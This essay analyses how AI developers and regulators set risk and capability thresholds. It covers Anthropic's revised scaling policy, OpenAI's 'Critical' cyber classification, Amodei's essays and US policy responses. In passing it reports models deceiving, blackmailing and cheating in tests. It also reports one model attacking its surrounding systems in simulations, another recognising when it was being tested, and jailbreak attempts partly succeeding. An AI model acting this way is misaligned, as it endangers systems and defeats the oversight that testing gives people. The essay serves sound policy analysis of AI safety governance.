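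Setting a capability threshold requires a judgement about which harms are worth tracking. OpenAI tracks abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An attack that killed 500 people would not meet this definition, nor would a slow rise in unemployment that governments could still reverse. OpenAI deals with smaller harms in other ways, but someone who cared more about them would have set a different threshold.

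Setting a risk threshold means judging how large a chance of harm people should accept. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves open how small the risk must be.

### One in ten thousand, or one in two million?

Nuclear regulators have set numerical thresholds for risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, or about 1 in 2 million a year. British regulators have treated a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year as the most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial site.

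Suppose Congress set a limit of this kind on the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from AI. The sceptical forecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.12% and the worried forecasters put it at 20%. Spread evenly over 77 years, these estimates come to about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 350 a year. The table also includes the limit in Gan's model, where a regulator tolerates a risk of about 1% a month for two or three years.

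| Limit per year | Who uses it | On the sceptics' estimate | On the worried group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | The regulator in Gan's model | Continue | Continue |
| 1 in 10,000 | British regulators, for industrial sites | Continue | Stop |
| 1 in 2 million | American regulators, for reactors | Stop | Stop |

The sceptical forecasters, who think the danger is remote, and the worried group should both want to stop under the American limit and carry on under Gan's. Their disagreement affects the decision only under the British limit, so choosing the limit can decide the policy before anybody looks at the evidence.

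The nuclear limits also cap the risk to each person, regardless of how many would die at once. An AI that might kill everyone could expose each of us to no more risk than a reactor next door. But many people think everyone dying would be much worse than the same number of separate deaths, because nobody would be left. Dutch planners have used a stricter guideline for hazardous plants, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. They allow an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred once in 10 million. If we extend the guideline to 8 billion deaths, the limit becomes about 1 in 64,000 billion billion a year. No developer could ever show that a model met it, so adopting it would amount to a permanent ban.

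A numerical limit on risk makes the value judgement explicit, but applying it requires an estimate of the risk, and nobody can reliably estimate the risk from superintelligence. Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, which they can test. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what their promises meant in practice.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy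 required only that a competitor be passing one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also revised the policy for reasons unrelated to competitors. In 2024 it stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards once a model could survive and replicate without human help at a certain level, because it had concluded that the level it first chose did not call for them. Karnofsky's approach depends on corrections like this.

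Karnofsky led the revision of February 2026 after joining Anthropic. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. It promises to delay only "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic clearly has the lead, and the delay lasts only as long as it keeps that lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither situation includes a close race in which one of the leading companies is careless, which is when many people would most want somebody to stop.

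Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". So the company dropped the promise because it had changed its view of the effectiveness premise, based on a forecast about its rivals, and not because it had discovered that AI was safer than it had thought.

I think Anthropic's values changed too. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. It now argued that the total risk to the world is what matters. Someone who thinks a company must not impose a grave risk on people without their consent should prefer the old rule, because the new one allows Anthropic to impose such a risk if stopping would leave the world in greater danger. We could not find out which rule is right by testing a model.

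Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any safety promise by an AI company as worthless. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour. But if well-informed observers never expected Anthropic to keep the promise, it did little to settle in advance whether the company would pause.

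By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI made a more specific promise in its April 2025 framework. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face the company had paused some frontier training runs, including some for Astra, for two weeks, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large run until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical,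 the first model it had put at that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. It had promised to halt development until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, which is weaker than promising to halt until outsiders agreed that the safeguards worked. It also tightened its rules before restarting the large run. But some development continued in August, while OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Whether that broke the promise depends on whether the duty to halt begins when a company suspects that a model is Critical or only when it is sure.

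Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of the work, strengthened its protections and restricted access. But a reader who saw "Critical" and "halt" in the same row of a table might have expected OpenAI to keep the model in the laboratory for more than two days. Reaching the capability threshold left open whether the risk was acceptable with the new safeguards in place, and OpenAI decided that itself.

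OpenAI's evidence was fairly good. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI had further filters and monitors behind them. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did. That result is less reassuring because Astra could often tell when it was being tested. Someone could accept all these figures and still think one in twelve is too many. OpenAI judged the remaining risk small enough without giving a number for how small it had to be.

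### One standard through four essays

Dario Amodei stated a standard of evidence in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be justified, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that addressed it. He wrote three more essays as the evidence came in, so we can check whether he applied the standard consistently.

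| Month | What he supported | New evidence he cited |
|---|---|---|
| January | Limited rules, chiefly on transparency | Deception, blackmail and cheating by models, mostly in tests |
| June | Compulsory testing, and a power to block a model's release | An Anthropic model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| September | A slower pace, coordinated between companies and then countries | AI speeding up AI research, and the break-in at Hugging Face |
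| November | Legal waiting periods, and a delay at Anthropic | No particular incident |

The facts changed between January and June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", citing Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the second row. The evidence on cyberattacks seems to meet his January standard, because the danger was present and specific enough to test for. But he also wanted compulsory tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, though he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. He was therefore asking for binding rules in those areas before there was concrete evidence. The tests are easy to defend because they would supply that evidence, but the power to block a release is harder to defend.

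Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that by September he was writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The facts had changed again, but his argument now depended more on a forecast of what a stronger swarm of agents might do than on the damage at Hugging Face. In June he had said that more aggressive measures might be needed once AI looked less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and the break-in did not show that AI had reached that point. Perhaps he had relaxed his standard of proof, though he could reply that a small incident is concrete evidence of a larger danger. His January wording allows both readings, so it is a poor trigger.

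In November he stressed that no incident had caused the delay. Mynavi News reports that the delay is meant to improve the models' alignment and the protection of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy). If the improvements are inadequate in January, Anthropic will wait longer. Here the burden of proof has moved, because Anthropic is delaying training until it is satisfied with its precautions, rather than going ahead until somebody finds a danger. This doesn't require a change of values. A six-week delay gives up little, so its decision threshold is low and weaker evidence can justify it.

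Amodei's values seem to have changed little. In January he criticised the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, and in November he still thought a pause undesirable. A year of alarming evidence moved him from supporting transparency rules to supporting waiting periods but no further, which makes sense if his threshold for a pause is much higher. His promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought AI could be built safely is also a conditional commitment, but it omits the most important detail, the evidence that would change his mind. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

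There are less flattering explanations for the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's shares began trading 11 days before the November essay, and that the company had already told investors about the delay in an October filing. Nobody outside the company had seen the original timetable, so outsiders couldn't check how much had changed. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement to investors would be legally risky. The delay may have been a good idea whatever Anthropic's motives were, but those motives affect how much we should infer from it about the danger.

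Others used similar words for a different standard. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, praised Amodei's January essay for its evidence-driven approach, while warning that Amodei had a financial stake in the subject. But Frazier wanted regulators to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". Proof is a higher standard than evidence of imminent danger, and the risk of an existential catastrophe could never be proven in time to prevent it.

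### The same events in Washington

The Trump administration had largely left AI companies alone until Anthropic unveiled Mythos, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). The administration then drafted an order for voluntary government reviews of new models before release. One version allowed up to 90 days for a review, while some companies preferred about 14. President Trump postponed the order on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it, saying that it "gets in the way" and that America was leading China.

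Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, talked him out of it in a last-minute call. This dismayed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led attacks could cause havoc in the banking system. Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later got Trump to sign a slimmed-down version. Officials with access to the same demonstration of what Mythos could do wanted different policies. They may have disagreed about the danger to banks, whether a review would reduce it, or how much of America's AI lead to risk for one.

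Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal within two days. His factual reason, given to a conference audience, was that AI "will not be taking over the rest of the world". He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also attributes his position to the contest with China. A convincing demonstration that models escape control would count against his factual reason, but it wouldn't show how much safety is worth giving up to stay ahead of China. Trump has not named any finding that would make him accept a slowdown.

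The heads of other companies were friendlier to Amodei, at least in public. Sam Altman agreed with him about pacing and promised to let in independent evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to unnamed sources cited by the Hindustan Times, around the same time Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by taking their concerns to Trump. Musk may want a slower pace but dislike that particular regulator. Even so, the executives who agreed that AI is moving too fast did not agree on who should slow it down.

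The administration later chose a voluntary accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and by the end of January each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and a board committee to review compliance. None of these milestones sets a test result that would stop a model, and the companies have not agreed on how they would respond to a bad finding.

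### Who holds the ropes?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a member of Anthropic's board who preferred the new, flexible policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and this worked because the sailors controlled the ropes. A company that writes its own threshold, tests its own model and decides what the result means can abandon the threshold at any time, because nobody else enforces it.

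Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about whether its precautions are adequate, though the board must also approve decisions that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of an internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. The people who build a model should not choose how much risk everybody else bears, even if they understand the model best, as the usual defence of these arrangements holds. Their understanding is a reason to let them help design the tests. Anthropic itself says third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

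Another objection is that companies can game whatever the threshold measures. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Precise tests also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance, partly because they could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real danger required. It instead asked its staff to make a case that a model was still well short of the threshold, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a careless company would find hard to satisfy on paper, and he asks how such rules could be enforced.

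Independent testers, penalties for concealment and milder consequences for crossing a threshold would all help. A company has much less to gain by hiding a result that triggers a 60-day wait than one that triggers an indefinite halt. Conditional commitments are therefore likely to work best for mild restrictions, which people disagree about least. A long pause gives the company the strongest reason to dispute the test, and its rivals have the most to gain if it stops.

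Putting the threshold in a law that applies to every company would partly solve the problem of competition. It would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise insofar as that reason was competition from American companies, but not from Chinese ones. It would also let elected legislators, rather than the companies, decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislators could change the threshold later, but only by a public vote.

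The 14-day limit on embryo research shows the difference between a threshold set in law and one that an organisation sets for itself. Parliament put Mary Warnock's proposal into law in 1990, when nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for that long, so scientists gave up very little by accepting it. By 2016 two teams had grown embryos to within a day or two of the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the limit from its list of prohibited work, as a company might revise its own policy. British researchers still had to stop at 14 days, because only Parliament could change the law.
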